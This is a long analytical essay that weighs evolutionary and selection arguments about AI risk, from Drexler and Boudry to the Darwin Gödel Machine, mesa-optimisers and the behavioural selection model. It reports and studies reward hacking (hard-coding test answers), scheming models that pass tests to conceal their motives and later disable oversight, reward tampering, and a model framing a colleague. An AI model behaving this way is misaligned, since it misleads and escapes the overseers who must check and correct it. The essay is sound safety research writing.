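Drexler adds that it is often unclear what would be trying to survive. A single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop. He accepts that models can behave as if they wanted to survive, because they learn from text by people who do. He also accepts that reinforcement learning or commercial pressure might produce such behaviour. He thinks these risks depend on particular conditions, which developers can change.

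Drexler is right about training, but his argument counts only against an inborn drive to survive, not against traits that happen to keep a product in use. Companies also choose between whole systems, and he says himself that they deploy systems according to how well they serve people. A product can lose its customers and disappear even if no copy of it ever tried to survive. Similarly, Hendrycks describes a system too entangled in a business to switch off, which lasts because removing it is expensive.

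He thinks the main danger lies there. In *The Resource Frame*, his January 2026 revision of the essay, he compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals and warns of systems bred to please people. Social media feeds have no aims of their own, but they already hold users' attention in ways that cause addiction and polarisation.

### The exchange of 2026

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, which criticised *Evolvable AI*, and a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The letter condensed Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which takes their objections one at a time. Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether current AI is anywhere near evolving uncontrolled.

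Müller and colleagues objected that the comparison with domestication presumes central control, whereas the process looks more like ecology than husbandry when many people select among open-weight models. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate decisions of thousands of people, who often had no plan. He adds that varied tastes should pull AI systems in different directions, as they did dogs, making it less likely that all the systems turn out selfish.

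That holds only where users' preferences differ. A fraudster and a novelist want different things from a model, but both may prefer one that is cheap, fast and unlikely to refuse. Any trait that tends to accompany the qualities they both prefer could spread among systems bred for different purposes. Müller and colleagues don't return to this point in their reply.

They had also argued that later selection can undo a developer's work. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform may then favour models that hold users' attention or get past content filters. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but attributes the harm to human intentions. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, which explains the result without a theory of selfish cigarettes. He thinks it is equally pointless to say that a poodle's genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

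Boudry's point about responsibility is good and matters for prevention, since a government can fine a company but not a program that copies itself. It matters much less for predicting what AI systems will be like, because even by his account people can breed systems that harm their users.

The argument about intelligence is harder to settle. Boudry uses chess programs to answer the worry that breeding AI for intelligence weakens human control. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and they now far surpass grandmasters but are no harder to control. He says a desire for dominance has to be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection.

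Chess is a weak test because a stronger chess program still only produces moves. Writing software and persuading people are useful skills that would also help a system evade control. In their reply, Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between utility and controllability. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Chess programs suggest that ability doesn't create a motive to escape, but Müller and colleagues are also concerned with how hard control would be if a motive came from somewhere else.

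Müller and colleagues also object that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says all breeding worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already mentioned one failure of this kind of breeding, in which breeders reactivated a dormant gene and produced poisonous potatoes.

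The precedent is less reassuring for software that millions of people use. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, but at a million uses a day the fault will appear about ten times daily. Every copy of the model has the fault, while a rare flaw that a dog breeder misses puts only one litter at risk. *The Selfish Machine* quotes a passage in which Darwin recognized this limitation, writing that people can select only for "external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on the whole organism.

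Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. A moth with misleading wing markings deceives in the biological sense because the markings help its genes spread, but he says a deployed language model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

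This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, which said that deceptive behaviour seems to reduce a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If so, deception does affect which features later models have. Retraining removes the deception that people catch, but a model whose deception goes unnoticed may do better than an honest one. How often that happens depends on how good the laboratories are at catching deception.

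The last disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harms of doing without a new technology. He cites opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, as a case where caution left children blind. He allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve an exception, which weakens his objection because those are what his critics fear.

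Boudry himself thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Well-behaved AI systems would help to hunt the feral ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides cite the experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It builds on the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all changes, so the 2025 system tests changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix or write software, and lets it produce modified versions of itself.

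The system keeps an archive of agents and picks parents from it. An agent's chance of being picked rises roughly in proportion to its test score and falls as it gains working children. An agent that scores 40% and has one child can therefore be more likely to be picked than one that scores 50% and has five. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked, so a low-scoring one can still have useful descendants.

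The chosen parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent first attempts ten coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, agents that score above 40% and rank in the archive's top two then attempt another 140.

The agents could rewrite their tools and their way of working, but not the parameters of the language model they ran on. The original agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines, replace short passages, and try a task several times before having a language model choose the best attempt. The agents could not alter the rules for keeping the archive or picking parents. Zhang and colleagues also chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench (real bugs in Python software) and Polyglot (programming exercises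 in several languages).

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Full Polyglot benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Each run produced 80 new agents, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The last two results are the most informative because they show that the new code also helped with a different language model and with tasks the agents had not practised on. Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, the line that led to the best SWE-bench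 agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent. A system that built only on its best scorer would have abandoned that line.

Müller and colleagues regard techniques like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry counts this one as breeding, because people set the tests and the tests largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about who controls copying. The technique is an evolutionary algorithm with a written fitness function, and its main novelty is that a language model writes the variants.

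Human control over the score doesn't guarantee a good result. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

Müller and colleagues have a better case about where the research is heading. They suggest letting future versions change the exploration process and evolve the tasks themselves. Other systems already do some of this. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* picks parents by the estimated promise of all their descendants and outperforms earlier methods with less computing time, but on the same two human-made benchmarks. People are still the breeders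 of a system that can edit its own procedure, as long as they write the final test and supply the computers. That would change if the system set its own tests and obtained its own computing power.

### Whether users count as breeders

People use the chatbots they like, without writing benchmarks, and companies build more of what people use. Boudry, in his answer about many breeders, treats this as domestication. He has a case by the usual definition, because people's choices determine which systems get copied. But the argument that breeding favours docile systems depends on the selectors having foresight. Someone who picks a chatbot for its pleasant manner isn't trying to shape the next generation, so the choice is what Darwin called unconscious selection.

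*The Selfish Machine* treats a similar case, the spread of songs, rituals and beliefs, quite differently. People do all the copying, yet Boudry and Friederich call the process relatively blind when people copy without much reflection. They say it can then work against human interests, as it does with superstitions and addictions. So by their own account, human choice can make selection safe only if people think about what they are spreading.

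AI users probably vary in how deliberately they choose. A law firm that tests three assistants on old cases acts much like a careful breeder, while someone who opens an app out of habit is more like a person humming a tune they can't forget. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that market competition can produce results that nobody in the market intended.

Boudry says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems obedient and helpful, even sycophantic. Hardly anyone asks for a flatterer, so many people helped to breed sycophancy without meaning to. The trait is very far from aggression or a wish to dominate. This example supports both Boudry's view of which traits human choice favours and his critics' view that human choice is not the same as control.

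Developers are better placed than users to exercise foresight, because a user controls one subscription, while a developer can see which traits millions of users' choices favour and retrain the next model to correct them. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for AI partly for this reason, arguing that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for what evolves. Developers who study the traits that users reward and decide which to keep are doing something close to what Darwin called methodical selection, while those who simply release whatever retains the most users are practising unconscious selection on a very large scale.

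Some systems may let people select with even less reflection. *The sterile society* argues that AI technologies such as recommendation algorithms continuously update their own criteria for success from users' behaviour, so that popular outputs from one round become inputs to the next. People still do the selecting when they click, but nobody has to examine what they are selecting for.

Rana and Singh propose assessing whether an AI system and its surroundings contain a working evolutionary loop, in which the system can create new instances, pass on changes, vary, face selection and act on the outside world. This assessment doesn't require deciding who counts as a breeder. They treat engagement and market performance as selection pressures, alongside survival and evasion. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and adapters. With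 these records, a developer could trace a trait like flattery back through earlier versions and see when users' choices began to spread it.

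## The case that training is itself a form of selection

Drexler argued that AI systems don't have to survive, pointing out that training keeps parameter values, not whole systems. Several alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, find this fact less reassuring. A trained network contains many internal patterns that affect its behaviour, such as a habit of checking arithmetic twice or of agreeing with the user. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high scores and weakens the rest, so it works as selection inside a single system. The stated objective determines which behaviour training keeps, but the network may produce that behaviour while pursuing a different goal.

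### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) focuses on one kind of pattern, internal search. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Many trained networks don't search either, but training could produce one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

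Such a network has an objective that nobody wrote. Suppose developers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and reward it for reaching a door. Two objectives fit this training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where the doors are always red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same score in every training maze, so more training in those mazes can't separate the two goals. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. Researchers have seen something similar with a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

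Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why training might produce internal search at all. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend, and the agent will face N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits, and training must spread what remains over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

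(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of optimisation in total, and each bit of search that a network does for itself takes 20 of them to build. With 10 situations to handle, a network that does no searching gets 100 bits per situation, while one built entirely for search gets 50. With 100 situations, the first network gets only 10 bits per situation, while the second still gets 50. Varied environments therefore favour networks that search for their own solutions. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and in 2019 they thought existing systems did not contain dangerous learned optimisers.

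Their example from nature is the human brain. Evolution favoured genes that spread, but people don't generally care how common their genes are, and many choose to have no children. They warn in a footnote that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny, and later critics have argued against it in some detail.

### What reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. Textbooks often describe a trained agent as trying to maximise its reward. Turner thinks this misreads the mathematics. In the simplest version of the methods he discusses, each update has the form

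change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward is a multiplier that sets how far the parameters move in that direction. The formula does not itself make reward a goal of the network.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, Turner sees no reason for it to do so, because past training has strengthened its computations about rubbish, not about the button. A robot that cared about tidiness might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

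Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was not persuaded. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour seeking reward over time. Trying to complete the task would score as well only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to value the task early on, then deliberately avoid situations in which reward and task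 completion diverge. He also proposed a weaker claim than Turner's, that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Byrnes's version is easier to defend. Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that a system would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was, because language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. In an Anthropic experiment that he cites, researchers gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward function, but it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

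### The behavioural selection model

Turner and Christiano disagree about which of several motives training will favour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare those motives. Its unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI system that influences the system's actions. A pattern gains influence when training makes the system's actions depend on it more. Its fitness is therefore how much it shapes later versions of the same network, rather than how many copies it leaves.

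They draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, a second network that scores its work. In outline, the graph runs:

the pattern's actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → the pattern's influence after release → long-term consequences of that influence

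Estimating a pattern's fitness means working out which actions it would lead to, then following the model's arrows from those actions to influence after release. This is easiest for motives, which in this model are tendencies to choose actions expected to bring about some result. The term implies nothing about feelings or about how the network represents anything.

Training can select for a motive that doesn't aim at reward. Suppose an agent is disposed to raise the reward figure stored in a log file. Editing the file doesn't change the reward used in training, so it doesn't strengthen the motive. But if the agent can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests. This raises both the logged figure and the real reward, so training strengthens the motive.

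Mallen and Shlegeris identify three groups of motives that do as well as possible in this graph. Fitness-seekers aim for influence after release or for a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers aim for a later consequence of influence, such as long-term power, so they need influence to get it. Kludges are collections of narrower motives and habits that together earn full reward.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, shows why the difference matters. For example, an agent might have to write a function that adds up prices, where one test mistakenly expects 31 instead of the correct total, 30. To pass the test, the agent adds a line that returns 31 for that exact list. Any of the three kinds of motive can produce this line.

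| Motive | Why the agent returns 31 | If developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Passing earns reward | It accepts | It does what would score well if it were still in training |
| Long-term power | Passing helps the motive to last until release | It probably refuses, to avoid exposure | It looks for chances to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
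| A habit of making tests pass | There is a test to pass | The response depends on its other habits | It hard-codes answers where it finds tests, and otherwise acts much as it did in training |

An agent that wanted to do what the user meant would return 30 and fail the test. When the scoring has flaws, the motive developers intend is therefore less fit than any of the three alternatives. Training could still produce it, because training never pushes behaviour all the way to the optimum, and a hack that an agent never tries can't earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris suspect that many current models finish training without discovering hacks that would have earned reward.

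They compare their method to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on starting probabilities as well as evidence. Here the evidence is fitness, and the starting probabilities depend on what the network learned from text and which patterns it learns easily. A single general motive may take fewer parameters than many special ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Habits are quicker to run because they skip reasoning about consequences. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which might favour schemers, though a commenter objected that the number of goals is weak evidence without an account of which ones networks readily learn.

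Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. The offer in the table's third column is one such test, and it would catch a simple reward-seeker. It would probably miss a schemer, because a schemer has a reason to pass the test. Repeated testing may therefore favour concealment, as Hendrycks warned.

The behavioural selection model partly answers Boudry and Friederich, who said that a system feigning docility would have to be selfish already. In the model, a scheming motive only has to appear once among the patterns a network could learn and then score well, without generations of blind competition. Whether it appears depends on starting probabilities, about which there is little evidence.

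### Evidence from models that cheat

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) come close to testing the claim that identical behaviour in training can have different results. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions hinted at both tricks.

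Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on other evaluations. In one scenario, an AI trading assistant could frame a human colleague to get itself expanded. Models from separate training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour. In other runs, Jose and Stastny added an instruction that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models also cheated, but their scores on the other evaluations stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

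Training rewarded both sets of cheating models in the same way, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Something about what cheating meant in context affected which other patterns training strengthened. But the evaluations don't identify the motives involved, and the result comes from one model and one set of tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran a related experiment and found no measurable benefit from such instructions, though they agree that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars make their result hard to interpret.

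Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's starting point by training it, before the coding tasks, on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had read no such documents. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, worked as planned. Models trained on them judged acts by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions after learning to cheat. The results differed perhaps because the second set of documents created a new association, while the first had to overcome one the model had already absorbed from ordinary text. In the terms of the behavioural selection model, the starting probabilities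 were hard to change, and the model's stated views did not reliably indicate what they were.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a different account of what training selects. It proposes that language models first learn to imitate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain the coding results, because a character who cheats against instructions is probably dishonest in other ways, while one who cheats with permission may not be. On this account, training still selects, but from characters that people have already written about, which makes a wholly alien motive less likely.

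Real systems don't yet fit any one type well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports cheating rates of 80% with the original prompt, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer would have intended. Either a stubborn habit or reward-seeking could produce these rates. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking, and describes fitness-seeking as in many ways safer than scheming.

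### What the model leaves out

Mallen has since said that the model omits a system's own reflection, which may be the main cause of AI motives. People sometimes revise their values after thinking them through, and the new values can be far from anything that evolution or upbringing rewarded. A capable AI system might do the same, and a causal graph of training rewards would not predict the values it reached.

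He also expects motives to change after release through something like culture. If every running copy of a model can read from and write to a shared memory, notes that influence behaviour may spread from copy to copy. Selection then acts on the notes as well as the parameters. He compares this to human motives, many of which owe more to cultural history than to natural selection. He expects this cultural process to matter more as AI systems gain better memory and keep learning while in use.

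The order of events causes a further difficulty. Suppose a model tries a crude hack early in training, is penalized and never tries anything similar again. It then won't find a subtler hack that might have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if training depends heavily on such accidents, their graph won't predict much.

### Pope on two levels of learning

Quintin Pope thinks arguments of this kind rely far too heavily on evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept AI systems safe stop working. Supporters of this prediction often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

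Pope replies that evolution and training act at different levels. Genes specify a brain and its reward circuits, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Evolution can change the genes of the next generation, but it never edits what an individual has learned. Gradient descent directly sets the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. To copy evolution, a developer would have to build a learning system whose objective did not mention human aims, give it about a billion times more learning than the outer process received, and never intervene.

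Pope calculates that if a human brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Nearly all of that learning used to be lost at death. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than genes can change. Pope thinks this explains the leap in human abilities, and that AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to start preserving.

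The same reasoning undermines a popular example of misplaced goals, in which evolution trained humans to reproduce but modern humans, in a new environment, use contraception. Modern people grew up in that environment, not on the savannah. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same learning system on different data, so comparing them reveals little about how a finished model will behave when its surroundings change.

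This is a strong objection to using human history as a forecast. It is much weaker against the behavioural selection model, whose main argument does not rely on evolution. The red doors, the simulated mouse and the coding experiment all involve ordinary training at a single level.

Pope attributes the human leap to learners that began passing on what they had learned. His explanation may also apply to AI systems after release, because shared memories would let them do the same. Pope says AI systems that refine their own training data are a riskier route to rapid progress, because repeated rounds could move them away from human values. He thinks the risk is manageable and expects smaller jumps than culture gave humans.

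### Sotala on what evolution selects

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI alignment, questions whether evolution had a single objective for humans to abandon. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, carrying 120 copies of a gene for paleness and 80 of the dark version. The breeder keeps every pale moth, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth kept contributes 100 reproductive cells, each original copy of the pale gene leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5.

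Those two figures are the genes' fitness. The breeder was aiming for paleness rather than fitness, which only measures how strongly the breeder favoured paleness. Sotala makes the same point about natural selection. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured dark colouring, and when the air cleared it favoured pale colouring again. The fitter moths spread both times, but the colour that made them fitter had changed.

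Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program trained to play the board game Go. Its training rewarded winning throughout, though the tactics that won might change as its opponents improved. He therefore expects an AI system trained towards one fixed goal to follow it more faithfully than humans follow genetic fitness, which was never a fixed goal.

He also thinks humans have stayed close to the drives evolution did give them. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. In one survey, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. He takes this as weak evidence that a trained system's values will last as its abilities grow.

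Critics replied that the drives may last while the behaviour changes radically. Curiosity and fear of death are ancient, but until recently they could not lead anyone to eradicate smallpox. An abstract drive does not specify a method, so a reasoner with new knowledge can act in ways that no earlier selection had tested. Sotala accepts this but doubts that it breaks with old values, since ancient people would have understood the wish to end a disease.

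Another critic pointed out that a man who understands evolution could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating to sperm banks, yet hardly any men try. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so nothing had selected for using them. In explaining the behaviour this way, Sotala also concedes the point that Turner and Hubinger and colleagues need, that a capable reasoner can know exactly what process shaped it and have no interest in serving that process.

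Much of the disagreement comes from comparing behaviour with different standards. Humans have been fairly faithful to the drives that evolution built, but not to the spread of their genes. An AI developer is in the position of someone who wanted the genes to spread. The agent that runs to red furniture is faithful to what training strengthened, but it fails by the standard of a developer who wanted it to find the door.

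AlphaGo doesn't settle the matter either. Its fixed criterion removes one source of confusion, but the reward for reaching doors was fixed too. One critic suspected that AlphaGo had no general drive to win, only a collection of tendencies suited to different positions. Sotala thought this likely, but argued that training would still have pushed all of those tendencies towards victory. That argument works for Go because the board and the rules stay the same after training ends, which isn't guaranteed in most other work.

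### Differences of kind and of degree

The difference in level that Pope describes is real, and Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed it. They call the route from genes to brain an information funnel and suggest that it pushes evolution towards compact, general-purpose brains, a pressure that direct training lacks. The difference narrows when developers use one learning process to design another, or let a model keep learning after release.

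Developers can also examine a half-trained model, change the reward and start again, which has no equivalent in evolution. But as the behavioural selection model shows, each intervention based on behaviour is a further selection step, which a pattern survives if it produces the right behaviour. Tools that read a network's internal computations might avoid this, because a pattern has less effect on how its own computations appear than on how the model behaves.

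Other contrasts are matters of degree. Sotala is right that natural selection changes its criterion more often and more sharply than a training run does, but developers also revise their rewards between models and combine many kinds of reward when training each one. Both processes can get stuck at a local optimum, like Alchian's grasshopper, and both modify what already exists. The associations Llama already had with cheating limited what Jose and Stastny could teach it, much as an animal's ancestry limits what its descendants can become.

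The ambiguity of the red doors also arises in both processes, because neither can separate traits that always occur together and do equally well. Developers have a practical advantage here, since they can paint some doors blue and train the agent again if they suspect it has learned to seek red things. But they first have to think of colour as a possible explanation, and a language model's training contains far more such coincidences than anyone has listed.

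## The case that training and environmental selection always run together

Developers can repaint a door, change a reward or discard a model because they stand outside the system and it depends on them. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the research programme AI Safety Camp, and his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, argue that an AI system that no longer needed people would undergo selection by its environment for as long as it kept learning. They also argue that no safeguard could control learning and selection together, and that humanity would be extinct within centuries.

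They call this argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material of a system, such as silicon for computers or living tissue for people. *The Control Problem* (2023) contrasts it with instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that AI systems with very different goals will all seek resources, because resources help with nearly any goal. Instrumental convergence comes from planning inside the system, whereas substrate-needs convergence comes from selection by the environment. Parts whose effects happen to get them maintained or copied become more common, even if nothing in the system planned those effects.

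### A machine that maintains itself

In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen defines a "fully autonomous AI" as one that consists of hard, standardised parts, keeps turning its inputs and existing code into new code, and can sustain itself without people or any other living thing. It would therefore have to run mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations as well as computers. Ellen doesn't expect anyone to build one in the next few years. He also cites Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build one, because the supply chains would cost too much and human workers repair themselves and adapt well to surprises.

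Ellen uses "code" to mean any stable arrangement inside the system that can affect what happens outside it, including software, the circuits of a chip and the layout of a sensor. He includes hardware because machines would build new machines, so existing hardware would influence which hardware exists later.

Such a system would learn in two ways. In explicit learning, the machine computes new code from its inputs and the code it already has, as in training by gradient descent. Implicit learning is Ellen's name for the selection of code by its effects in the world.

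Suppose a system uses explicit learning to compute two versions of a program that schedules repairs in its data centres. Version A happens to send spare parts first to the type of computer it is stored on. Those computers last longer, so more copies of version A survive. This is implicit learning, and it doesn't require any instruction to favour version A.

These two kinds of learning form a loop. Computation produces new variants, some survive in the world, and later computation builds on those. Ellen thinks this answers the common view that evolution is too slow and stupid to matter. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated that a gene with a 3% advantage would need an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 (2 × ln(100,000) / 0.03). Ellen objects that his calculation covers only random copying errors passed from parent to offspring. A learning machine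 would compute its variants and could send a useful one to existing hardware in milliseconds.

He also objects to the constant 3%, because an advantage can disappear when the surroundings change, as the glucose-averse cockroaches' advantage did once there was no bait. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's calculation, but it is also a problem for Ellen's conclusion, which requires selection to push in one direction for centuries. Selection can't easily do that if a variant's advantage keeps changing.

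The loop is plausible, and researchers have already built a simple version. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes models that train themselves on strategies that persist in an environment, without an elaborate designed reward. Most of the improvement came from keeping strategies that worked repeatedly and pruning the rest. Without being told to, the models also learned to fail deliberately to get informative error messages. According to the paper, this arrangement makes reward hacking unstable, so learning and selection can reinforce each other without making a system worse.

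### One machine as a population

Selection requires a population. A commenter on Ellen's essay asked how a single AI system could evolve if it had no rivals.

Ellen answers that the system would be a population of parts, with different code stored on different pieces of hardware. The system would have to keep replacing hardware as it wore out, and some arrangements of code would be better than others at getting their hardware maintained and reproduced. He argues that denying selection would occur requires assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

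Lewontin's conditions include variation, which is certain here, and heredity, which is doubtful for much of what Ellen calls code. A factory prints every chip of a given type from the same design, so a microscopic flaw in one chip doesn't reappear in its replacement. Ellen is right that hardware would influence which hardware gets built next, but selection also requires offspring to resemble their parents. Sometimes they would. For example, a machine tool with a slightly crooked axis might cut crooked parts for the next one, though checking each new tool against a common standard would stop the flaw from being passed on.

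Software and trained parameters pass the test easily. It is less clear who would control the copying. Ellen compares evolution to engineers who try variations until one happens to work, but engineers choose which variation to keep. An AI system that tested its own parts and ordered more of the best ones would also be breeding them. Selection that nobody controls would act only on differences that the system failed to notice or couldn't correct.

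The argument from quadrillions of variants is therefore weaker than it seems. With that many variants, at least one will almost certainly have some advantage, but the advantage may just be a cooling fan that lasts slightly longer.

### What error correction leaves

If copying were perfect and nothing new were added, there would be no variation to select. Engineers can get very close to perfect copying. If each stored copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being wrong, and a vote among nine has about a 1 in 80 million chance. Anders Sandberg, who has discussed the argument at length with Ellen and Landry, made a related point in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025). Once error rates are below a certain threshold, people can combine unreliable processes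 into a much more reliable one, and he thinks something like this might happen with AI.

One critic went further and proposed that a well-designed AI system could carry enough error-correcting codes to avoid corruption until the heat death of the universe. Ellen replied that errors become harder to define at each successive layer of a computer. Redundant copies repair a flipped bit. Checksums, short numbers computed from a message, detect damage to data sent over a wire. Neither stops a malicious program that arrives intact, so engineers add virus scanners, but these don't detect whether a neural network has learned something harmful.

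This is a good answer to the critic, because error correction compares a copy with an original, and newly learned code has no original. If a repair program computes a bad new rule, nine perfect copies will preserve it. The remaining variation therefore comes mostly from the system's learning and from changes in how its parts are connected. The system can't eliminate this variation unless it stops learning.

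Even so, the system could decide how much variation to allow, and could test new code before installing it widely. Ellen doubts that such tests would be enough, because code can behave differently once it is connected to the rest of the system. He points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden response to one particular input) in a neural network and make it computationally infeasible to find. Selection would not deliberately hide harmful variants as an attacker hides a backdoor, but it would preserve any that the tests missed.

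### Why Ellen thinks no goal would last

A system that tests its own code needs a standard to test it against, and Ellen argues that the standard would also drift. A goal depends on some code and hardware to carry it out, and if they fail to maintain themselves alongside competing variants, the goal disappears too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that goals and intelligence can vary independently. Ellen replies that even if a computer could hold any goal for a time, it couldn't hold every goal equally well. For example, a goal whose pursuit destroys the machine can't last.

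Ellen uses the parasite toxoplasma as an analogy. When it infects a rat's brain, the rat stops fearing the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite infects the cat. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but its intelligence doesn't protect it. He admits that the comparison is flawed, because a variant that redirected part of an AI system might help the rest of the system to grow.

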